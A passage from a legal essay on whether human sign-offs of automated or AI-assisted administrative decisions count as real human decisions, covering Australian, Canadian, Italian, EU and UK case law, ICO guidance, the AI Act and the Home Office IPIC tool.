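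Australian courts have gone further in one line of cases. In *Tickner v Chapman*, which Pasquale discusses, a minister had to consider people's representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find the facts and arguments, but said the minister had to know what they were before evaluating them. Justice Kiefel reasoned that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations.

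A summary by a language model is open to the same objection, and an official may find it harder to ask the model what it left out than to ask a colleague. Pasquale mentions a later case with more than 700 pages of submissions and thinks it enough for the minister to attend to the main arguments and supporting points, without reading every page. If there are too many cases even for that, he would have more decision-makers appointed or have Parliament widen the group who may decide. But the duty in *Tickner* came from a particular statute and fell on a minister who could not delegate it, so a routine suspension may require much less.

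Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, as Pasquale recounts it, a model analyses the hearing transcript and documents and recommends a ruling, which a human referee signs or revises. The state expected this to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can read a short draft in that time, but can hardly consider a hearing transcript. Referees also have a reason not to disagree, because the agency investigates the discrepancy whenever they reject a recommendation. Critics of the plan say that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a mistaken finding that nobody examined could survive an appeal.

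### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

The more basic question in *Pintarich* was whether a letter from a public body contained a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and the rest interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest.

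The request went to Mr Celantano, who discussed a payment arrangement with Mr Pintarich and the accountant. According to Mr Celantano's note, Mr Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. The trial judge accepted that Mr Pintarich might have left the discussion thinking that one payment would end the matter.

On 8 December, Mr Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and describing this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Mr Celantano did not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then continued to consider his request to cancel the interest, refused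 it twice in 2015, and in May 2016 agreed to cancel only a small part.

Mr Pintarich argued that the letter had already used up the power to cancel the interest, so there was nothing left to decide in 2016. All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, settled both the tax and the interest, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Mr Celantano had decided to give Mr Pintarich time to pay, but neither he nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest. The majority accepted that the result might look unfair, but thought such a situation would rarely arise.

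Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had authority over the request, had discussed it and had deliberately generated the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. He thought agencies should not be able to disown their letters by citing an officer's private thoughts. He also doubted such cases would stay rare, because departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

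The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and argued that the legal idea of a decision should change with the way agencies work. Otherwise, people harmed by automated errors may have little redress. The tax office maintained that the majority had followed existing authority, a position that the law firm Sladen Legal criticised in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

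The case is about a template letter, and it does not establish that a careless sign-off is void. Ms Rowe looked at a screen and concluded that Mr Osei's payments should stop, which was a mental process, though a poor one. The majority's test would matter more if she had approved 600 suspensions with a single click, because Mr Osei could then argue that nobody had reached a conclusion about him and that, in law, nobody had suspended his benefit.

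The same test that hurt Mr Pintarich, who wanted to hold the agency to its letter, might therefore help Mr Osei, who wants to escape a decision. Kerr's approach still seems better for accountability. Under it, an agency could not deny making a decision it had sent out in an official's name, and a claimant could still challenge a batch approval on the ground that the official had fettered her discretion or considered nothing.

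### When a statute attributes the decision to an official

A legislature can remove this uncertainty by deeming a computer's output to be the decision of a particular official or agency. Kerr cited a 2011 Australian statute on business names as an early example. Huggins reports that by 2017 a journalist had found 29 federal provisions that let computers make decisions. Brennan and colleagues put the number at 46 by 2024.

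OPC advises that such a provision must name a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency, although the note somewhat inconsistently also allows the agency itself if it has its own legal personality. Nobody then has to prove that a mental process took place. The claimant knows whose decision to challenge, and a parliamentary committee knows whom to question.

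*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes "responsibility scrutability", whether outsiders can identify the responsible official or institution, from "decisional scrutability", whether they can understand the reasons for a decision. Deeming provides only the first. A chief executive may be the legal author of 50,000 suspensions without having seen any of them. She can fairly be required to explain why the agency used the system and how well it worked, but it would be a fiction to say that she misjudged Mr Osei's claim.

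Deeming may protect a case handler from blame for an automated decision, since the law does not treat the decision as the handler's. It may also leave the claimant with no official who both knows the file and feels entitled to change the result. Brennan and colleagues want officers to have the power to substitute a correct decision for an automated one. Drafters who grant that power have to consider appeals, because it may be unclear whether a claimant can also ask for a review of the substituted decision.

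Most deeming provisions best suit decisions that depend on plain facts. In 2026 the Australian government proposed going further for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The Bill as introduced would have let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They urged Parliament to exclude such matters from automation except where it would clearly benefit the person, and to name the officers legally responsible. A provision of this kind would supply by statute the mental process of deciding that the *Pintarich* majority could not find in Mr Celantano.

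The government kept automated decisions in the amended Bill, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) confirms. It also required the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The resulting Act is in force. Advance notice helps people see that a computer will decide, but it gives no official a reason to look at a particular case.

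Australia has no general law on automated decision-making yet, although a royal commission recommended one in 2023 after Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney proposed her own mandatory scheme in the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*.

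### Canada's visa officers and Chinook

Canadian courts have mostly dealt with software by finding that an official made the decision. The leading example is the Federal Court of Canada's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a permit to start a business installing and servicing lifts and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022 because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when his permit expired. In the notes, the officer also criticised the business plan, which forecast first-year profits of over C$540,000 without evidence of any clients and did not provide for a warehouse.

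Mr Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had produced the refusal through Chinook, software that visa officers use to work through applications. He said the decision could not be reasonable until somebody explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that this was irrelevant. The court had to ask whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and to do otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

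This reasoning is easier to accept when the notes deal with an applicant's own business plan than when there is only a click on a screen. It is also incomplete, because dictation and fettering are faults in how an official decides, and a reasonable result does not rule them out. The court held that visa applicants are owed little procedural fairness because they have no unqualified right to enter Canada. A person about to lose an existing benefit may have a stronger claim to a careful process.

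*Haghshenas* is also weak authority on systems like Ms Rowe's. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department maintains that Chinook only presents data in a more convenient form and neither makes nor recommends decisions. If that is right, the case shows that an officer may use a better display, but not what happens when an officer adopts a recommendation without thinking.

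Later rulings have followed the same course. In one, described in Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, the court dismissed a family's concerns about Chinook as speculation. It relied on *Haghshenas* and three other decisions from 2023 for the view that using the software is not presumed to be a problem. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses *Mehrara*, a 2024 ruling, and concludes that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such use.

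Applicants may struggle to offer more than speculation. In another Federal Court of Canada case, applicants argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the court could not review the refusal properly because the department had not kept some of the information the software produced. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* recounts that a similar complaint about missing spreadsheets came up in *Ocran* in 2022, but the judge dismissed that case on other grounds and left the point open. It seems unfair to require clear evidence that software decided in an officer's place when the department has discarded records that might show this.

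### Italy's rule that a person must be able to refute the system

Italian judges have looked more closely at the system itself. Galetta and D'Ancona, in *Italy*, trace the case law to an algorithm that assigned teachers to state schools after a 2015 reform. The regional administrative court of Lazio rejected it, reasoning that no algorithm could provide the guarantees in Italy's general law on administrative procedure.

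The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took a different view in April 2019. In judgment 2270/2019 it accepted full automation of standardised procedures that involve no discretion and rely on certain, objectively verifiable data. It found support in the constitution's provision on public administration rather than in a statute that mentioned computers, whereas OPC would want express legislation for the same step. The Council also held that a court must be able to assess whether the automated process is correct in all its components, far more than Justice Brown thought necessary in Canada.

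In judgment 8472/2019, issued in December 2019, Italy's Council of State set three conditions for automated administrative decisions: transparency, non-discrimination and non-exclusivity. Non-exclusivity means that a decision with legal effects on someone must not rest solely on an automated process. An official has to check the automated result and either validate or refute it. The Council drew on EU data protection law, which has its own tests of human involvement.

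It is unclear where this human contribution has to occur. Galetta and D'Ancona also read the principle as requiring the authority to verify the algorithm in advance and to keep testing and updating it. Testing cannot refute a particular result, though a department might argue that testing the model was enough, without anyone looking at Mr Osei's claim. The Italian data protection authority has set a more concrete requirement for triage in tax cases. Qualified staff must carefully assess the overall position of each taxpayer the system selects before summoning that person.

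Legislators have since adopted the principle in Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code, which requires a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that an authority may therefore need an identifiable person who can explain the algorithm to competing bidders. That person would also be in a position to confirm or reject its results.

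Law 132 of September 2025 extends the approach to public administration in general. Under Article 14, agencies may use artificial intelligence only to support their work. They must respect the official's independence and power to decide, and that official "remains solely responsible" for the resulting measure or procedure. Agencies must make sure the people affected can find out how the system works and that its use is traceable. They must also take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff can use it responsibly. The law also leaves clinical decisions to medical professionals and judicial decisions to judges.

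### Responsibility without the means to decide

"Solely" could mean only that a person, and never the software, is responsible. It could also mean that the official who signs is responsible and the managers who bought and configured the system are not. The second reading would make Ms Rowe a moral crumple zone by statute. It also fits badly with the rest of Article 14, which protects her power to decide and requires her employer to train her. Those provisions would have little point if her responsibility did not depend on her having that power and training. The better reading is that the law presupposes an official who can decide.

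Some officials have no authority to change the result a tool gives them. Australia introduced a tool in July 2024 to assess older people for aged-care funding, and human assessors have to accept its result, according to Brennan and colleagues. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool. If a statute made these assessors solely responsible for the outcomes, an applicant could name the assessor in a complaint. The assessor could explain what information they had entered, but could not explain why the applicant deserved that level of funding, and could not have given a different answer.

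A legislature can require an office-holder to answer for decisions they never made, as deeming statutes do, and within constitutional limits it may make someone pay for harm that was not their fault. But if a case handler can only press "approve", naming her as the responsible person does not show that anyone with lawful authority considered the case.

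## When a human review counts as a human decision

Data protection law gives Mr Osei another way to challenge the suspension. If no person really took the decision, the department stopped his benefit by solely automated means. In the UK it would then have to tell him so, let him respond and contest the decision, and have a person intervene if he asked. These safeguards do not apply to an ordinary decision by an official, although Mr Osei could still appeal against it.

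The safeguards exist because an official can notice that a case is unusual, whereas a system responds only to what its designers or its training data covered. But they require time and money, and an agency can try to avoid them by having someone click "approve" at the end. If any click counted as a human decision, a department could automate 50,000 suspensions and call them human decisions without anyone reviewing the cases.

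An organisation's label for its system is a poor guide to whether a human makes the decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, notes that many organisations classify their tools as "decision support". It infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because people remain involved. It also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and show little about what the checkers look at.

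### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for this right: the decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal effects or significantly affect that person. Italy's non-exclusivity principle draws on Article 22.

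TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that organisations may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law allows them. A benefits agency can realistically rely only on legislation, because it has no contract with claimants and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent.

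The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The agency had given a bank a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the bank turned her down. The agency argued that it had not made an automated decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting her.

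The court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's remark that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank would not know enough to explain it.

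Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the body that calculates the score, rather than just on the lender. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

As Verfassungsblog notes, the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave and did not investigate it themselves. In a later case, someone would have to prove how strongly the recipient of a score relies on it, and the recipient usually holds the figures that would show this.

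### Applying the judgment to triage scores

Ms Rowe's position resembles the bank's. If officers in an EU benefits agency suspended 97 of every 100 claims in the high band, the agency could hardly deny that they drew strongly on the score. If they checked each claim and suspended 60, the score would matter much less to the result. The court gave no figure for when officers draw strongly on a score, so an agency anywhere in the wide range between these two rates could not be sure of its legal position.

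The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a benefits agency may calculate the score and take the final decision itself. The gap in legal protection that worried the court is then smaller, because the claimant can put every question to the same body. But it would be odd if an agency could avoid Article 22 by building its own model instead of buying scores.

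The other difference is that a triage score may determine only who gets a closer look. DWP's employee does not see the risk rating, so cannot use it when refusing an advance. A court would have to decide whether the referral alone significantly affects the applicant. An hour's delay probably does not, but a two-week delay might if the applicant has no money for food.

Officials can also come to rely on a score meant only to advise them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Police data falls under separate legislation, and EU court judgments since Brexit do not bind British courts, but similar reliance on an EU agency's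 triage score could bring that score within Article 22.

A later judgment makes that classification more useful to the person affected. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the material to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's. A claimant whose triage score counted as an automated decision could ask for the same explanation, which an official like Ms Rowe could not supply.

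Regulators enforce Article 22 against organisations. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if the fine survives the appeal, it will not establish which employee, if any, should have looked at a driver's case.

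In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission's text would still apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so courts would still have to deal with cases in which the human reviewer is only nominal.

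### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament has since replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically if they provide the four safeguards in Article 22C, which Mr Osei would receive. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many disability benefits depend on.

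Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore settle a doubtful case in an agency's favour, but only with Parliament's approval.

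Police and prosecutors follow parallel rules in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, but these cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Someone wrongly detained because of an automated match might therefore have to depend on a review they don't know about.

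The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March, gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
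- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. If Ms Rowe's department suspended payments automatically and she looked at the file only after Mr Osei complained, her review would be one of the safeguards, but it would not make the suspension a human decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either.

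The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision. It rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also advises organisations to record how the person was involved, which requires more than the name of whoever approved the case.

In the original version of Mr Osei's case, Ms Rowe acted before the payments stopped and had the authority to refuse. But nobody had told her how often the flags were wrong, and she did not open the payroll record. The suspension therefore probably fails the last two criteria. Under the ICO's approach, the department took a solely automated decision, although an administrative court might well find that Ms Rowe made it.

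These findings can both be right because they serve different purposes. The data protection test determines which safeguards the department owes Mr Osei, not whether Ms Rowe was careless. If it determined both, an official could escape blame by paying less attention, since the decision would count less as hers.

The new rules also weaken the incentive to use a nominal reviewer. An agency that admits it automated a decision now mostly has to provide safeguards, whereas before it also had to qualify for one of the exceptions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) calls the UK framework more permissive than the EU's, but warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain. A public body may still be reluctant to admit automation. If a statute requires an official to exercise discretion, conceding that no official was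 meaningfully involved would help a claimant argue that nobody exercised it.

The guidance still seems to be a draft as of autumn 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO expected to publish a final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where it is relevant. That code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. For now, the five criteria are the regulator's reading of the law, and a judge could read it differently.

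### What the ICO found when it looked at employers

The ICO has also examined how reviews work in recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions. The software gave each candidate a suitability score, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage by hand.

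The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, employers were using tools that score job candidates to make solely automated decisions. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool sorts candidates into green, amber and red. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.

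The same recruitment round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions. Evidence that staff carefully reviewed another applicant's case does not show that a person decided Mr Osei's. An instruction to review every case does not show this either, since the manager in the case study had received that instruction.

These findings also undermine the inference in the ICO's impact assessment that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. Most of the employers had said their decisions were not automated because people were involved, and they were wrong. However, the ICO does not give the proportion of individual decisions that went unreviewed, and hiring differs from benefits work. Hiring managers look for good candidates and neglect low scores, while fraud officers spend their time on the claims that look worst, so benefits claimants whose cases get no attention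 may welcome that.

### The person who oversees a high-risk system

Adding a human reviewer does not exempt an agency from the EU's AI Act of 2024, because the Act's duties do not depend on who takes the final decision. The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system's provider (its developer or supplier) can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that the system only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. An EU agency using a risk score like the one in Ms Rowe's department could not avoid the Act by calling the score decision support.

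Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
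- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

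Ms Rowe's screen would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because she can hardly understand the system's limits without knowing that four in ten flags are wrong. But the article concerns what she is able to do. If her department gave her an excellent screen and she still approved everything without reading it, the provider might have complied in full. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable. They place duties on the provider and the agency, and leave any consequences for her to employment law and other rules.

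The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example when a system compares a face on camera with a database of wanted people. Article 14 forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" is important. If each of two reviewers wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm only about one in a hundred. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, the rate stays at one in ten. (The error rates are invented.)

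EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to record events automatically, and Article 26 normally requires the agency to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified the result, but Article 12 does not expressly require this for benefits systems. An agency could therefore have a log of everything its benefits model did that doesn't show who reviewed Mr Osei's case.

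None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment it adopted on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they already had into compliance. Until the duties apply, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

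### The reviewer who has never disagreed

A hypothetical colleague of Ms Rowe opens every payroll record, has proper training and can reject any recommendation. She has reviewed 200 recommendations and approved them all.

She seems to be meaningfully involved under the ICO's criteria, none of which sets a minimum rate of disagreement. The first criterion refers to "actual impact on the outcome", which would exclude her if it meant that a reviewer had to change some results. But in its recruitment findings, the ICO describes the test as whether a person *can* exercise real influence before the decision takes effect. That reading is more sensible, because otherwise someone reviewing a very accurate system would have to reject a few correct recommendations to make her decisions count.

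The SCHUFA test is less favourable to her because suspension follows a flag in all cases, not just almost all. But she may have agreed with the score without drawing on it. If she would have reached the same 200 conclusions from the payroll records alone, the score did little more than determine which files she opened. The EDPS says agencies should presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. It does not offer this as a legal interpretation, but the presumption is a sensible precaution for an agency that does not know why its staff agree.

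The system's error rate helps show whether a reviewer agrees out of care or habit. Suppose tests show that 1 in 1,000 recommendations is wrong. The chance that 200 files contain no errors is then about 82% (0.999 to the power of 200), so her record is consistent with careful review. If 1 in 50 is wrong, the chance falls to under 2%, and she has probably missed something. At the four-in-ten error rate in Ms Rowe's department, the chance that even 20 files contain no errors is about 1 in 27,000. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the files reveal them.

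An agency can also test the reviewer by hiding the system's recommendation on some files until she has reached her own view. If her decisions still match the system's, she is exercising judgement and agrees with it. If she starts clearing claims that the system flagged, she probably relied more on the recommendations than on the records in her earlier approvals.

### The case that no official sees

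A hypothetical council receives 1,000 reports about children in a month, and its software closes the 300 with the lowest risk scores before any social worker reads them. One of the 300 concerns a girl who is later badly hurt. Nobody signed the closure of her case, so there is no case handler to hold accountable for it.

The ICO's draft guidance defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Closing the report fits this definition, and no person was involved. To count as significant, the closure must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The guidance lists health and access to essential services among the relevant matters, and warns that a decision that matters little to most people may matter a great deal to a child at risk. The council therefore probably made a significant, solely automated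 decision about the girl.

The safeguards would not help her much. She cannot contest a closure she does not know about, and the person hurting her might read a notice sent to her home before she does. Article 22C works better for someone like Mr Osei, who notices at once that his payments have stopped.

The ICO rejects arguments like the claim that a council manager decided all 300 cases by setting the threshold, because people design a system long before it reaches a conclusion about anyone in particular. However, it makes an exception for simple rules. If a person decides in advance which payment cards a business accepts, the software that rejects other cards only carries out that decision. A council rule to close every report about someone over 18 would probably qualify for this exception.

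This exception could leave a gap. HMRC's search for claimants who had been abroad too long also applied a rule that people had written, so HMRC could argue that the system decided nothing when it flagged a family, even if the payments stop without anyone reading the family's file. The better view is that the exception should not cover the search, because matching travel records to a claim involves analysing personal information, which an accepted-cards rule does not. But the draft does not settle the point, and agencies that use simple rules have a reason to prefer the reading that exempts them.

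In fraud triage, a low score usually helps the claimant, because the department pays without asking questions. But Article 22A also covers favourable legal effects, and the ICO's examples include approving a benefit. If the score alone leads to payment, the department technically owes the safeguards even to claimants who have no reason to complain. The parallel rules for the police avoid this by covering only adverse effects.

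A system can also screen a case out without closing it. If social workers can read 40 reports a day and 45 with higher scores arrive each day, they will never reach a report at the bottom of the queue. The report is still open, but the result for the child is the same as if it had been closed. Once the council knows that nobody will read the report, it should treat leaving it in the queue as a decision.

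Reading 30 of the 300 closed reports each month would not make the other 270 human decisions, because the ICO does not accept spot checks for that purpose. But it would show the council roughly how often the score misses a child in danger, so the manager who sets the threshold could no longer claim not to know.

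## What a recorded sign-off shows

Nobody signed for the 300 reports that the council's software closed, but Ms Rowe did sign for Mr Osei's suspension. If he complains, the department can produce a log entry with her name, the time and the word "approved". It might offer this entry as evidence that she approved the suspension, that she had authority to do so, that she saw his file, that she considered it, and that she had reasons at the time. These are separate claims, and the department may be able to prove her identity and authority without having any evidence that she considered the file.

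### Which records support which claim

| Claim | Records that support it | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| This official approved the action | Account name, login method, time of approval | Whether a colleague used the account |
| The official had authority | The delegation or instruction in force that day, the official's post | Whether the power covered this type of action |
| The official saw the file | The recommendation, the system version, a copy of the data displayed, a list of documents opened | Whether the official read what was on the screen |
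| The official considered the file | Time spent, questions asked, any override or change to the recommendation | Whether the official spent the time on this case |
| The official had reasons at the time | A note written before the action took effect, with its author and any later edits | Whether the note gives the real reasons |

The agency has to keep the recommendation itself, because it may be impossible to recreate. If Ms Rowe's department retrained its model in July, running Mr Osei's claim through the new version in September could give a different score, and an investigator would then judge her against a score she never saw.

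The data can change too. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, UK border staff raised more than 6,500 incidents after the Home Office gave them a temporary way to report errors in its new border system, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records by March 2026. Removing a false record helps the traveller, but an investigator who later opens the database cannot see what the officer saw unless the department kept a copy.

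Summaries cause a similar problem. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) describes a Home Office tool that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. If an official works from such a summary, having the transcript on file does not show that the official read it. The department would need to keep the model's unedited summary and a log of whether the official opened the transcript.

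The time an official spends on a file is better evidence that they did not consider it than that they did. Nobody can read a forty-page file in twelve seconds, but an official who has a file open for twenty minutes may be doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, staff can leave files open until it has passed. A short time can also mislead, because the official may have read the papers the day before in another program. In Ms Rowe's case, the most useful evidence would be the payroll program's log, which would show that she never opened Mr Osei's record.

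Few agencies are likely to keep all of this unless they set out to. For instance, the event logs that the EU's AI Act will require for benefits systems do not have to identify the reviewer.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation in IPIC

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, shows what a sign-off looks like in a working system. Immigration enforcement staff use it to find people for a possible next step, such as preparing their removal from the country. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people according to set conditions. *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists the redacted manuals and training guides published by Privacy International, a London campaign group.

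The Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) is for users with "manager" access, who filter recommendations by criteria such as age, nationality and location, and allocate them to a group of caseworkers. When a caseworker clicks "Get Next", they receive the highest-priority recommendation.

The reviewer looks through the information in IPIC and must also check Atlas, the main casework system, and any other Home Office systems before making a decision. To accept the recommendation, the reviewer then:

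1. clicks "Accept"
2. clicks "Submit" to confirm that they have recorded any updates in the casework system.

To reject it, the reviewer:

1. clicks "Reject"
2. ticks at least one reason from a list
3. writes an explanation
4. clicks "Confirm".

The reviewer should also update the other systems where applicable, which helps stop IPIC from recommending the same person again. A reviewer who needs more time can put the recommendation on hold, but this also requires a reason and an explanation. Acceptance is therefore the only choice a reviewer can make without giving a written reason.

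According to the manual, the written rejections are meant to help identify faults in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. But an acceptance moves a person closer to removal, and the department learns nothing from it about what the caseworker thought.

IPIC's downloadable report records the staff ID of whoever accepted or rejected a recommendation, and the date. It also shows who allocated the case, to which group, and whether anyone later changed the decision. This is good evidence of the reviewer's identity but weaker evidence of their authority, because "manager" and "caseworker" in IPIC refer only to levels of access, not job titles or grades. Someone would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the reviewer had the legal power to take the next step.

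The unredacted fields in the report do not include the time spent on a case, the other systems the reviewer checked, or any reasons for accepting a recommendation. The redacted parts might include some of these, and Atlas may have its own access logs. The report can also omit a decision. If two people review the same recommendation at the same time, both can decide, but IPIC saves only the later decision. The Home Office considered this very unlikely and had received no reports of it.

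A manager can ensure that nobody reviews a recommendation by allocating it to a group with no caseworkers. The manual suggests this as one way to exclude unwanted recommendations. The report would then identify who allocated the case, but there would be no reviewer to question. This probably suits most of the people concerned, since they avoid enforcement action for now.

The manual is partly out of date. It refers to a casework database that the department has since replaced with Atlas (Home Office, *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users*, 2025). The steps for accepting and rejecting may also have changed.

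### Privacy International's complaint

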